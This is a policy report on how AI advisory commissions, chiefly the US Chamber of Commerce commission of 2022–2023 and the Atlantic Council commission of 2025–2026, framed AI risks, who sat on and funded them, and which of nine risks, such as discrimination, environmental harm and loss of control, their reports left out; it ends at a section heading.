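# How Business, National Security and Civil Society Commissions Define AI Risk, and Which Risks They Leave Out

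## What AI commissions do and how to tell what they leave out

An AI commission is a temporary body of appointed members that hears evidence and publishes recommendations on artificial intelligence policy. Many do the same job under another name, such as task force, working group, advisory council or expert group. Between 2018 and 2026, the US Congress, the European Union, American governors and state legislatures, a business federation, a Washington think tank and several campaign groups all set up such bodies. The members had to decide what counted as an AI risk before they could advise lawmakers on it, and their definitions differed.

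Some permanent institutions with legal powers are also called commissions, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, and the European Commission, the EU's executive. In this report, a commission is a body that gives advice and then dissolves.

### Why legislators use them

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 commissions that Congress has created since 1989. One reason for creating them is that legislators and their staff have limited expertise because they cover many subjects at once, while a panel of specialists can spend a year or two on one. State legislators have even less expertise to draw on. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) links the spread of state AI committees, which 31 states had set up by the time of the study, to policymakers' limited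 technical knowledge and resources. It also found that the committees' reports focused more on benefits than on risks.

Commissions also give legislators political cover. Opponents find it harder to dismiss a bipartisan panel as partisan, and members who never face voters can propose things that a senator would not. Legislators get credit for tackling a controversy without taking a position on it, and they can blame the commission if its report is unpopular. Critics call this "blame avoidance".

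A commission can also write the text of a law, as a working group did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act that required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job. Critics attacked the act's breadth and its cost to business from the start, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), and the legislature tried and failed to repair it. Governor Jared Polis set up the working group in October 2025. According to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the group released a proposal in mid-March 2026 and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim". Polis signed the new law, which dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, on May 14.

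Most commissions have much less influence than that. Their recommendations are only advice, and the Congressional Research Service notes a longstanding complaint that Congress mostly ignores them. Congress has rarely limited its own power to reject recommendations, but it did so when it arranged for a commission's list of military base closures to take effect unless both chambers voted down the whole list.

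### Who convenes, who sits and who pays

People often describe a commission as "industry-convened", which conflates who convened it, who its members are and who funds it. The convenor sets up the commission, writes its mandate and picks its members. The members hear the evidence and put their names to the result. The funders cover the costs and may have no other role. Companies can fill any one of these roles without filling the others.

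| Commission | Who convened it | Who sat on it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce commission, 2022–2023 | The Chamber, a business federation | Eleven members at launch, with a former Democratic and a former Republican congressman as co-chairs | The Chamber, whose technology centre commissioned the work |
| Atlantic Council commission, 2025–2026 | The Council, a think tank | Twenty-one members, fourteen of them from technology or industrial companies | The Council, whose 2025 donors included seven of the members' employers |
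| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Congress | Fifteen members, with Google's former chief executive in the chair | The federal government, whose departments also lent staff |

Only the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's commission was convened by industry in the strict sense. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Testimony AI Commission Report* (2023), submitted to a House committee, the Chamber's technology centre wrote "we commissioned" of the panel. The Chamber also appointed people from outside business. TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* lists eleven members at launch, and in *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, a statement to a federal hearing on the Chamber's behalf, Crenshaw described the members as coming from industry, academia and civil society. One member later wrote about the experience in *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*,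 published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Industry had far more seats than other groups on the Atlantic Council's AI commission, although the Council is not a trade association. The Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) lists executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, alongside the Mozilla Foundation's director and a few lawyers, consultants and Council insiders. Several of these companies also fund the Council. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) puts Amazon Web Services in the band from $500,000 to $999,999; Google and Accenture in the next band down; Meta, Microsoft and Snowflake in the one below that; and Nvidia between $50,000 and $99,999. The US Departments of Defense and State each gave $1 million or more. *GeoTech Partners*, an undated page from the unit that housed the commission, also lists Accenture,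 and the chief executive of Accenture's federal arm co-chaired the commission.

These gifts went to the Council as a whole, so they do not show that anyone bought a commission. Council staff wrote the chapters, and the Council requires donors to accept its control over content and conclusions. That rule is a reasonable guard against a donor editing a chapter, but it has much less bearing on the mandate and membership, which the Council settled before the writing began.

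Governments convened the remaining official bodies, including the EU's expert group of 2018 and California's working group on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Sources can disagree even about who convened a body. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) credits the Colorado rewrite to a bipartisan legislative committee, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon and the news syndicator ArcaMax credit the governor's working group. ArcaMax reported that the group included technology companies, business groups, and progressive and labour organisations.

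The worry behind the phrase "industry-convened" is regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the industry it should restrain. A commission's membership list can't establish capture, because company engineers know things about their systems that nobody outside does, and some companies want stricter rules than their rivals do. Showing capture requires showing that the advice would have been different without the industry members, which is the hard part of any study of industry influence.

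### Framing: one hiring algorithm, three problems

Framing is the choice of what to call a problem, whom it threatens and what kind of remedy follows. For example, witnesses at an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission hearing on January 31, 2023 framed software that ranks job applicants in very different ways.

In *Testimony Presented to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, Moore (2023), speaking for the American Civil Liberties Union, described AI in hiring as a discrimination problem. Her precedent was Duke Power, a company that dropped open segregation in the 1960s and brought in general-knowledge tests that kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department. She argued that hiring software can quietly do the same thing because it may draw on criminal, eviction and credit records in which Black and Latino people are over-represented. She cited a study in which a standard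 AI tool selected 50% fewer Black applicants than human recruiters did. Because the people at risk are applicants, her remedies are public: new guidance, enforcement, and oversight transparent enough for rejected applicants to find out what happened.

Crenshaw, appearing for the Chamber, treated the same tools largely as a question of compliance. He said employers already had to comply with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act, and that a "patchwork" of state and local rules would add to their burden. He opposed compulsory third-party audits because nobody had yet set standards for auditors. Three years later Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, written by the law firm for employers, described the duties in the original Colorado act as "onerous requirements". This framing leads to lighter rules, such as Colorado's new law, which requires notice,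 disclosure, record-keeping and a human review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, called the same deleted provisions "important safety and testing requirements".

Crenshaw's testimony also uses the competitiveness frame, in which the danger is that distrust or heavy rules will slow AI down and the United States will lose its lead. As remedies, he proposed federal research money, science education, shared computing power and open government data, which he suggested could help train hiring tools.

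The two witnesses agreed more about the facts than about anything else. Crenshaw wanted regulators to compare an algorithm with the human recruiter it replaces, and Moore's 50% figure is such a comparison, though she conceded that few controlled tests of this kind existed. A better study might have settled how biased the tools were, but the witnesses would still have disagreed over who must run the tests and who pays when an employer fails one.

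### Five places where a risk can drop out

A risk can drop out at any stage from a commission's mandate, through its evidence, draft and recommendations, to the resulting law.

A commission's mandate can exclude a risk without anyone arguing against it. When the Atlantic Council (2025) launched its commission, it set six areas of work under the heading of US competitiveness: innovation, supply chains, energy, government adoption and oversight, talent, and alliances. A member worried about biased hiring software would have had to raise it under one of those. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, the commission's director recalled a mission from Congress to maintain America's "advantage" in AI, so concern about falling behind a rival was built into the work before the first hearing.

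The evidence a commission hears depends on whom it invites to testify. The Chamber's commission heard 87 witnesses in five field hearings, including a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and Doug Bloch, then political director of a Teamsters union council. Bloch said that talk of robots taking jobs was largely hyperbole and that the bigger threat to his members was being supervised by software.

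Drafting is the stage outsiders see least. Staff usually write the text, and unless a commission publishes successive versions, readers can't see which paragraphs were cut.

Bloch's comments to the Chamber's commission are relevant to the recommendation stage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Commission 2023* (2023) makes four headline proposals on the workforce, which cover education, retraining, visas for skilled immigrants and better data on AI's effects on workers. These proposals keep jobs as a topic but leave out supervision by algorithm.

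At the last stage, lawmakers may ignore a recommendation, weaken it or enact it whole. Colorado law already included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the working group's proposal omitted it, and the legislature removed the duty by enacting the proposal almost unchanged. ArcaMax still counted Colorado among the few states with rules that address discriminatory uses of AI.

### Nine risks and four grades

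This report compares the commissions against a fixed list of nine risks. Most of them correspond to a heading in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a much fuller catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere maintain. The percentages, from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), are the share of 65 published risk frameworks that named each heading.

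| Risk | Closest heading in the Repository | Frameworks naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Privacy and surveillance | Compromise of privacy | 59% |
| Jobs and working conditions | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 41% |
| Concentration of power | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% |
| Environmental harm | Environmental harm | 38% |
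| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 57% |
| Military accident and escalation | No heading of its own | n/a |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% |
| Falling behind a rival country | No heading of its own | n/a |

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Like weapons misuse and military escalation, it is a possible source of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or damage on a national or global scale.

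The last row covers the fear of losing the race between companies or states, which several American commissions share. The Repository instead lists that race as a cause of unsafe systems, under the heading "competitive dynamics", which 21% of the frameworks named. The checklist includes the fear because so many of the commissions' recommendations rest on it, but including it is not an endorsement.

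To build the Repository, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases, consulted experts and followed up references. They recorded every risk they found, with quotations and page numbers, and adjusted an existing classification until all the risks fitted. The resulting classification has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines 24 subdomains within these. A second scheme sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it occurs before or after release.

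The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly. Its first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks (*Repository Update*, 2025). The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Policy researchers now use the repository much as this report uses the checklist, but on a larger scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, announces a project that matched over 1,000 governance documents to the repository's categories.

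Each risk is graded as absent, mentioned, discussed, or recommended on in a commission's report. "Recommended on" requires a proposal for some specific action. In its summary, the Chamber commission warns in half a sentence that AI could "promote bias", and a report that went no further would rate "mentioned" for that risk. The commission also urges heavy investment in new ways to test and validate military AI, which is enough for "recommended on" under military accident. The grades are this reference's own reading of each text, and another reader might grade a borderline passage one step higher or lower. A risk is graded "absent" only after a search of the full report, including synonyms, because, as Slattery and colleagues warn in the journal version, people use different words for identical concerns.

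### Reading an absence

Even specialists who set out to classify AI risks usually leave most of them out. The average framework in the Repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covers 19. A commission of busy executives or retired officials with a deadline is unlikely to do better, so a gap or two in the checklist is normal and doesn't show negligence.

A commission's mandate can legitimately exclude some risks. The British government confined its 2023 AI Safety Summit to the most advanced models, arguing that other international forums already handled other questions. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many civil society groups saw the narrow scope as co-optation by corporate interests; most of those in town met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The government's argument holds if other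 bodies are in fact handling the remaining questions, which can be checked. An omission starts to matter when several commissions leave out the same risk, each assuming that another body is handling it.

A commission can mention bias in its introduction without committing to do anything about it, so the step from "discussed" to "recommended on" is better evidence of its priorities than the step from "absent" to "mentioned". The grades are also coarse, since a report that recommended only a retraining scheme would get the top grade for "Jobs and working conditions", even if the scheme offered nothing to the workers Bloch was talking about.

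The checklist omits misinformation and people's over-reliance on chatbots, though both are in the Repository, so it will understate the coverage of a commission that cared mainly about deepfakes. Treating AI's harms as a list of risks also shapes what gets noticed. Migineishvili and colleagues draw on legal scholars who argue that regulating by risk takes the adoption of a technology for granted and tends to miss the harms that are hardest to quantify.

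## The US Chamber of Commerce commission of 2022 and 2023

The US Chamber of Commerce launched its Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation in January 2022 and released the final report under the same name on March 9, 2023. The Chamber asked the commissioners to consider what AI would do "economically, individually, and globally" and to give policymakers independent, bipartisan advice. These terms did not exclude any of the nine risks.

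Two former congressmen, John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, chaired the commission. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies (Salesforce, IBM, LinkedIn, Bank of America and the data firm LiveRamp), three for think tanks (the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute) and two for universities (the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon). The Chamber listed civil society among the commissioners' backgrounds, which must refer to the three from think tanks, since none of the ten came from a trade union, a civil rights group or a consumer organisation.

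Most of the commission's members from companies held jobs in ethics, privacy or governance. Rachel Gillum worked in Salesforce's office for the ethical and humane use of technology, Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy officer, and Osonde Osoba researched fairness at LinkedIn. Much of the report's chapter on regulation covers bias, privacy and compliance, the subjects these members worked on every day.

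The commissioners held five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington. In Cleveland, a doctor described software that detects a blocked blood vessel in a stroke patient's brain and alerts the medical team at once. The commissioners took such cases as their model for AI at work and concluded that AI was "best positioned to augment the workforce, not replace it".

### The three requests for evidence

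Alongside the hearings, the commission issued three public requests for written evidence, on how to define AI, how to balance fairness and innovation, and how AI will affect the workforce. These gave anyone worried about biased software or lost jobs an obvious place to send evidence. None covered cyberattacks, market power, electricity use or systems that escape human control, so specialists in those subjects had little reason to reply. The second request also presented fairness as something to trade off against innovation.

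Many of the replies to the request for a definition were about how much software a law would cover. The Chamber's technology centre complained that the EU's draft definition could cover almost any modern software, and the commissioners recommended a definition limited to systems that "learn and adapt over time". Software that screens out disabled applicants using a fixed set of rules would fall outside that definition, however much harm it did.

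The replies that the commissioners cite by name came mostly from business, including Deloitte, U.S. Bank, the Association of Test Publishers and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association. They most often cite the Chamber's own technology centre, whose submissions appear in more than forty footnotes. Of the eighteen footnotes in the passage on fairness and bias, nine cite the centre, six cite a framework from the software trade association BSA, and none cites a civil rights group.

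The business evidence in that passage raises a real problem. To test whether a hiring tool treats racial groups alike, a company needs to know the applicants' race, but privacy rules often discourage it from collecting that information. The centre also argued that every data set and human decision has some bias, so companies should aim to find and reduce the harm. However, nobody in those pages speaks for the applicants.

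The footnotes cite the centre's submissions for several recommendations, including the narrow definition, the principle that rules should be technology-neutral, and the call for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The centre that convened the commission was therefore also one of its main witnesses. The footnotes don't prove that the centre influenced the recommendations, since technology neutrality is a common idea and the commissioners may already have believed in it.

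The commission recommended heavy spending on military safety, although no request mentioned it. The Washington hearing dealt partly with national security, and one commissioner, Chris Meserole of Brookings, had co-written a paper on AI competition with China that the security chapter cites. The passage on military safety cites no witness, so the idea probably came from the commission's members.

### Five pillars and what each asks of a regulator

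The commission built its advice on regulation around five principles, which it called pillars.

Under "efficiency", a regulator first checks whether the laws it already enforces apply to AI. The Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had begun to do this, with guidance on how consumer, credit and disability law apply to algorithms. Lawmakers step in only where existing laws leave a gap. The commissioners' example was deepfake pornography. Almost every state has a law against sharing revenge porn, which legislators could extend to fabricated images. The commissioners conceded that this approach needs money and information. Agencies lacked technical staff, and without compulsory disclosure an official may be unable to tell whether an opaque system complies with the law.

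"Neutrality" means regulating what a system does rather than how it works. For example, a lending regulator would apply the same test to a neural network as to a loan officer. This principle makes it hard to justify rules for a powerful general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

The third pillar, "proportionality", is risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for greater dangers. The commission suggested three tiers: low to medium, high, and unacceptable. It objected to the EU's draft law, which listed eight entire fields as high-risk, because uses within one field differ so much. For example, an AI tool that directly affects a patient's care is riskier than one that helps choose early drug candidates. The commission wanted a compulsory impact assessment for AI that affects legal rights, safety, freedom, or access to housing, education, employment and health care,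 to determine whether a use was high-risk. High-risk systems would have to meet legal requirements before release.

This arrangement lets a company make the first judgement about its own product. The commissioners partly recognised this problem and suggested that companies might have to disclose their assessments to agencies or to a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They declined to recommend mandatory outside audits, for the reason Crenshaw gave at the hearing on hiring software, and added that a company could shop around for a lenient auditor.

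The commission's principle of "collegiality" rules out a single AI regulator. Health agencies would oversee medical AI and financial agencies would oversee lending, with NIST supplying common definitions. A coordinating body would sit above them, modelled on the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Some witnesses preferred a stronger model, and one wanted to "bottle the FDA", the agency that approves drugs before sale. The commissioners replied that the FDA's slow reviews often delay lifesaving treatments.

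The commission's idea of "flexibility" favours soft law, meaning standards and codes of conduct without legal force. The commission expected that the United States "will largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation" because the technology changes so quickly. For low-risk uses, regulators would have mostly soft law to work with. The commission also advised against banning whole categories of AI use unless the conduct was already illegal or as extreme as the practices in the EU's draft prohibitions.

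### Why a business federation's commission asked for rules

One of the commission's six main findings was that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and could also diminish individual rights and hold back useful technologies.

The commission's economic argument depends on public trust. David Hirschmann, who ran the Chamber's technology centre, wrote in the foreword that "for Americans to reap the benefits of AI, people must trust it". One witness cited a 2021 survey in which a majority of Americans in both parties wanted government oversight of algorithms, and many distrusted AI to process loan applications, make hiring decisions or drive. If people distrust a product, they avoid it, and the investment behind it doesn't pay off. The commissioners expected too little regulation to lead to legal uncertainty and "low adoption rates". They also worried that states and cities would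 fill the gap with an "uneven patchwork" of laws, and the Chamber later used this complaint to campaign for a single federal rule.

The survey supports the claim that people distrust AI and want oversight, but it does not show that regulated technologies spread faster. The commissioners' favourite historical example suggests the opposite, since they credited the internet's commercial success to a "light-touch approach" at the start. The claim that regulation speeds adoption is consistent with this example only if a few well-chosen rules produce most of the trust, which the commissioners assumed without testing.

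Basing the case on trust also affects which harms get attention. A rejected loan applicant or a patient whose records leak may well blame AI and stop using it. Far fewer people will avoid a chatbot because of its electricity consumption or because three companies own the market. Trust can also rise without any reduction in harm, as it might if policymakers followed the commissioners' suggestion to teach people about AI by working with social media influencers and putting public figures on podcasts.

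### Grades for the nine risks

These grades cover the executive summary and the chapters that set out the recommendations.

| Risk | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Recommended on | Compulsory impact assessments where AI affects access to jobs, housing, education or health care |
| Privacy and surveillance | Recommended on | A "robust federal privacy law" and support for privacy-protecting technology |
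| Jobs and working conditions | Recommended on | Retraining, better data on the labour market, possible aid for displaced workers |
| Concentration of power | Discussed | Only "large, well-funded organizations" can work effectively with the largest data sets |
| Environmental harm | Absent | The environment appears only as something AI "protects" |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Mentioned | A comparison with "controls on nuclear technology and weapons" |
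| Military accident and escalation | Recommended on | Testing of military AI, whose failures could have "potentially catastrophic consequences" |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | A Pentagon principle that users must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system |
| Falling behind a rival country | Recommended on | The United States is "at risk of losing its competitive advantages" |

The commission went further on jobs than might be expected of a body convened by a business lobby. It was sceptical of forecasts of mass unemployment. In 2013 two Oxford researchers had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers. The commissioners replied that employment had since grown 16.4% among insurance underwriters, which they described as the most exposed occupation in that study. But they accepted that AI might now reach law, journalism and coding, and suggested benefits for displaced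 workers, modelled on the federal programme for people who lose jobs to foreign trade. They also pointed out that the tax code favours spending on machines over spending on workers' skills, and asked policymakers to consider reducing that bias. The executive summary, which many more people will have read, mentions only better "incentives for businesses to invest in retraining".

The commission discussed surveillance mostly as something the Chinese government does to its citizens. In the United States, it dealt mainly with personal data held by companies, although it also wanted agencies to vet AI and report on its accuracy before using it in high-risk settings.

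The grade for loss of control is based on one sentence in the security chapter, a Defense Department ethical principle that requires the ability to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior". The commissioners never describe a system that resists correction or that people can no longer stop. They do write that machine-learning systems "often fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways", but their concern is a weapon that malfunctions and starts a war, and their remedy is better testing.

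The report also says little about misuse. The commissioners cite the National Security Commission's 2021 warning about "AI-enabled threats" and quote a Washington witness who described a "full-spectrum attack" on the United States by its adversaries. Both passages are about hostile states, and the recommendations that follow cover codes of conduct, procurement and allied investment. The closest passage on private misuse is the nuclear comparison in the table, where the commissioners accept that the government might need to keep some areas of AI out of public hands but don't name any. The chapters contain nothing on criminals who use AI to write malware or design a pathogen.

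The grade for concentration of power is debatable. The commissioners saw that storage and computing costs keep small companies and independent researchers from working on large language models. They proposed wider public access to data, partly to "level the playing field". A generous reader could count that as a recommendation on concentration of power, but the commissioners offered it mainly to speed up innovation and proposed nothing to limit the companies that already dominate.

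The environmental gap is the clearest of the nine. The co-chairs credited innovation with environmental gains, and the introduction lists protecting the environment among AI's present uses. The commissioners discussed who could afford the enormous computing capacity that large models need, but not the power it consumes.

### Two witnesses who did not change the recommendations

Doug Bloch, the Teamsters official worried about supervision by software, asked the commissioners in Palo Alto for two remedies, collective bargaining and government regulation. He predicted that "the fight of this century for workers will be around data" and thought workers should have a say in what happens to that data and a share of the profit.

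The U.S. Chamber of Commerce report quotes these remarks at some length and repeats part of them in large type in the margin. The enlarged quotation, "all the talk of the robot apocalypse was a lot of hyperbole", leaves out the threat he went on to describe, so a reader skimming the page would think his testimony was reassuring.

Bloch's testimony appears in the report but had no clear effect on its recommendations. The text around it recommends "responsible AI" frameworks, so that people who work with AI understand its risks, but does not cover bargaining or control of data. Two later passages come closer. One endorses giving people notice and an explanation whenever an automated system makes decisions about them, and a right to ask what data it has collected about them. A driver could use this to find out why the software had marked him down. The other supports autonomy for workers who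 use AI tools. Neither passage refers to Bloch or gives workers a say in whether an employer installs such a system.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told the London hearing that it was a "mistake" to try to compete with China, and that democracies should instead move away from its authoritarian use of technology and unite to defend liberal values. The commissioners presented her view fairly, as the position that the goal "should not be to compete at all", but recommended more investment in AI and robotics, more skilled immigration and faster patents to keep the American lead.

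The commission's answer to her testimony came largely from earlier work by one of its members, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. He had published an opinion article in *The Hill* in May 2021, eight months before the commission existed. The competitiveness chapter cites the article six times and takes from it the contrast between Chinese "techno-authoritarianism" and European "techno-paternalism", as well as the case for treating AI as the United States had treated the early internet. Thierer worked for a think tank, so in this case a member's settled view outlasted contrary testimony without any company official being responsible.

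The commission recommended closer work with like-minded governments, which matches half of what Véliz asked for. Other witnesses wanted the same thing as a way to beat China, so it is hard to establish whether she influenced the recommendation. She also proposed that companies stop buying and selling personal data. The commissioners reported the idea in one sentence and made no recommendation on it. Their proposals on data favoured wider access and sharing, with technical safeguards for privacy.

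### How far the date excuses the gaps

The commission gathered its evidence in 2022 and published its report days before OpenAI released GPT-4. It mentioned ChatGPT once, in a list of everyday assistants with Alexa and Siri. It expected generative models to "underlie many new AI systems" and saw this as a reason for agencies to coordinate. But it held its hearings before most lawmakers had tried a chatbot like ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to expect a chapter on frontier models.

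Timing is therefore a reasonable excuse for the thin treatment of loss of control. It is a weaker excuse for misuse, because the commissioners quoted a 2021 warning about it, and hardly an excuse for energy or market power, because they had already noticed the scale of computing involved.

The commission's principles would also have made catastrophic risk hard to address whenever they were written. Such a risk may come from a model's general abilities, before it has any particular application, but under the neutrality pillar, lawmakers should regulate applications and outcomes. The risk tiers rank each use by its effect on individuals and communities, mainly on their legal rights and access to services. This ranking suits a hiring tool but gives a regulator little guidance about a model that could help someone build a weapon, unless the government first places that ability in the small class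 of things the public may not have.

Thierer defended the commission's approach in an essay that the R Street Institute published the day the report came out. He wrote that the commissioners had heard concerns about privacy, security, physical safety, discrimination and disinformation, and had tried to address them in a balanced way. He had learned from serving on several earlier task forces on online safety and free speech that such problems have no single solution. He argued that media products once took years or decades to change but digital ones now change within weeks, so rules written for today's systems would soon be out of date.

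Thierer argued mainly for "humility about our ability to forecast the future". He thought officials should expect to be wrong, publish guidance in numbered versions as software companies do, and revise it as problems appear. NIST had just done this with version 1.0 of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and Thierer presented the two documents as complementary. On this view, a missing risk matters less than it seems to, because officials can add it later.

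That answer works well for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired. An agency can find a biased lending model, fix it and compensate the borrowers. The answer works poorly for a failure that does most of its damage the first time. The commissioners accepted this for military AI, where they wanted extensive testing before a system was used. They did not explain why no civilian system could need the same caution.

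Thierer also applied his doubts about forecasting to the commission's own proposals. Retraining was one of its main recommendations, and he cited a new R Street study which found that past government retraining programmes often misjudged which skills workers would need.

### Submission to the Senate

Two months later, the Chamber submitted the report to Congress for the record of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Quaadman (2023), an executive vice president at the Chamber's technology centre, sent it with a letter dated May 15, 2023, to the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley.

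Quaadman told the senators that AI might add $13 trillion to global output over the next decade and bring advances in productivity, health care and consumer benefits. He summarised the commission's advice as a risk-based use of existing law, with a way to fill gaps. About the downsides, he wrote that "challenges will also emerge". The letter does not mention bias, privacy, lost jobs or military accidents, although the commission had made recommendations about all of them. It also leaves out the commission's finding that a failure to regulate would harm the economy. The recommendations and the finding were only in the attachment.

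## The Atlantic Council commission of 2025 and 2026

The Atlantic Council launched its GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence on November 5, 2025, and published the commission's final report on June 1, 2026. An earlier GeoTech Commission ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered technology leadership, supply chains and global health security. The new one dealt only with AI. Fred Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president and a member of the commission, said in the launch announcement that the aim was to "deliver actionable strategies to secure US leadership".

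The commission worked for eight months and published a less detailed record of its evidence than the Chamber's commission did. The Atlantic Council thanks five contributors by name for briefings and other help, but its report lists no hearings and quotes no witnesses, so outsiders can't tell which concerns the commissioners heard but left out.

### Who held the seats

Companies held fourteen of the twenty-one seats, counting the two co-chairs and the executive director.

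| Member's line of work | Seats | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy, government affairs or external affairs | 6 | AMD, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Siemens USA |
| Business with the public sector | 3 | Accenture Federal Services, Amazon Web Services, Atlassian |
| Responsible or ethical AI | 2 | Microsoft, Salesforce |
| General management, strategy or cloud engineering | 3 | Arista Networks, Cisco, Snowflake |
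| Posts outside these companies | 7 | The Atlantic Council (3), the Paladin Global Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the law firm Skadden, a consultancy |

Nine of the fourteen company members on the Atlantic Council's commission had jobs dealing with governments, whereas most company members on the Chamber's commission worked on ethics, privacy or governance. Rachel Gillum of Salesforce sat on both commissions.

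The Council describes the group as leaders from government, industry and academia, but no commissioner's listed job was in government or at a university, trade union or civil rights group. Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, came closest to representing the public. Kempe wrote in a column for the Atlantic Council that the members' companies were together worth nearly $18 trillion, roughly a quarter of the US stock market.

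Four members of Congress represented government as honorary co-chairs: Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado), and Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Suzan DelBene (D-Washington). Young said at the launch that the point was "ensuring we beat China in the global technological race", while Hickenlooper spoke of an AI future "that serves humanity". In the month the report appeared, Obernolte and a Democratic colleague released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Jung (2026) describes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* as the latest attempt to override state AI laws.

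The report names no sponsor and gives no budget, so the only public funding record is still the donor list for the whole Council. Besides the members' employers, the list includes Paladin Capital Group, the investment firm behind co-chair Kemba Walden's institute, as giving between $100,000 and $249,999 in 2025. Anthropic does not appear, though several donors are anonymous. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known for its grants on catastrophic AI risk, was among the largest donors, at $1 million or more. The list therefore doesn't suggest that the donors share a single view of AI.

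According to a notice on the commission's web page, the Atlantic Council's *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the findings should not be treated as endorsed by every commissioner or commissioner's employer. Readers therefore cannot safely take any sentence in the report as the position of a company such as Google or Anthropic.

### Harms as a drag on competitiveness

The commission's first finding is that "competitiveness requires public trust and optimism", which it bases mostly on polling. In polls cited in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79% to 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. Gallup found that 60% of Americans somewhat or fully distrust AI. The commission concluded that the United States cannot compete well if its people mainly see AI as a threat to jobs, children, energy bills and the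 environment, and as a source of existential risk.

That conclusion is about what Americans think of AI, which a government could change by reducing the harm or by persuading people that the harm is small. The commission called the concerns "real" and asked policymakers to manage them, which favours reducing the harm. Its later chapters use both methods, depending on the subject.

Electricity prices rose nearly 21% between 2021 and 2024. To address energy bills, the commission proposed that data centres pay the full cost of any power infrastructure built solely for them, plus a fair share of projects that also serve other customers. Several members work for companies that run large data centres and would have to pay these costs.

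The commission relied more on persuasion when it addressed water. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of ten thousand people or more. The energy chapter compares this with the 118 billion gallons a day that the country uses for irrigation, and calculates that the water needed to produce one hamburger would serve about 71,000 ChatGPT searches. The commission judged the issue "largely overhyped" and recommended recycling systems along with "more vigorous public education campaigns" that compare data centres with farms and golf courses. But national totals are a poor guide to the effect on a dry valley that relies on one aquifer, and the chapter concedes that scarcity can be a real problem in places such as Arizona.

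The commission proposed nothing to protect children. Apart from the one sentence in the first finding, the report mentions children only as pupils who need to learn about AI.

The argument that distrust holds a country back resembles the Chamber commission's claim that people avoid products they distrust, and it has the same weakness. The Atlantic Council commission cites a Gallup survey in which more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily or weekly, even as their hopefulness about it fell and their anger rose. Young people seem able to distrust AI and use it anyway. Distrust may do more damage through politics than through the market. Kempe's column describes thousands of people in Salt Lake City protesting against a planned 40,000-acre data centre, and he worries that China can push ahead "without these constraints".

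The commission's first finding gives existential risk a narrow meaning. Its examples are "catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare", so the term covers wars that people fight with AI but not AI systems that escape human control.

### Cyberattacks and who gets there first

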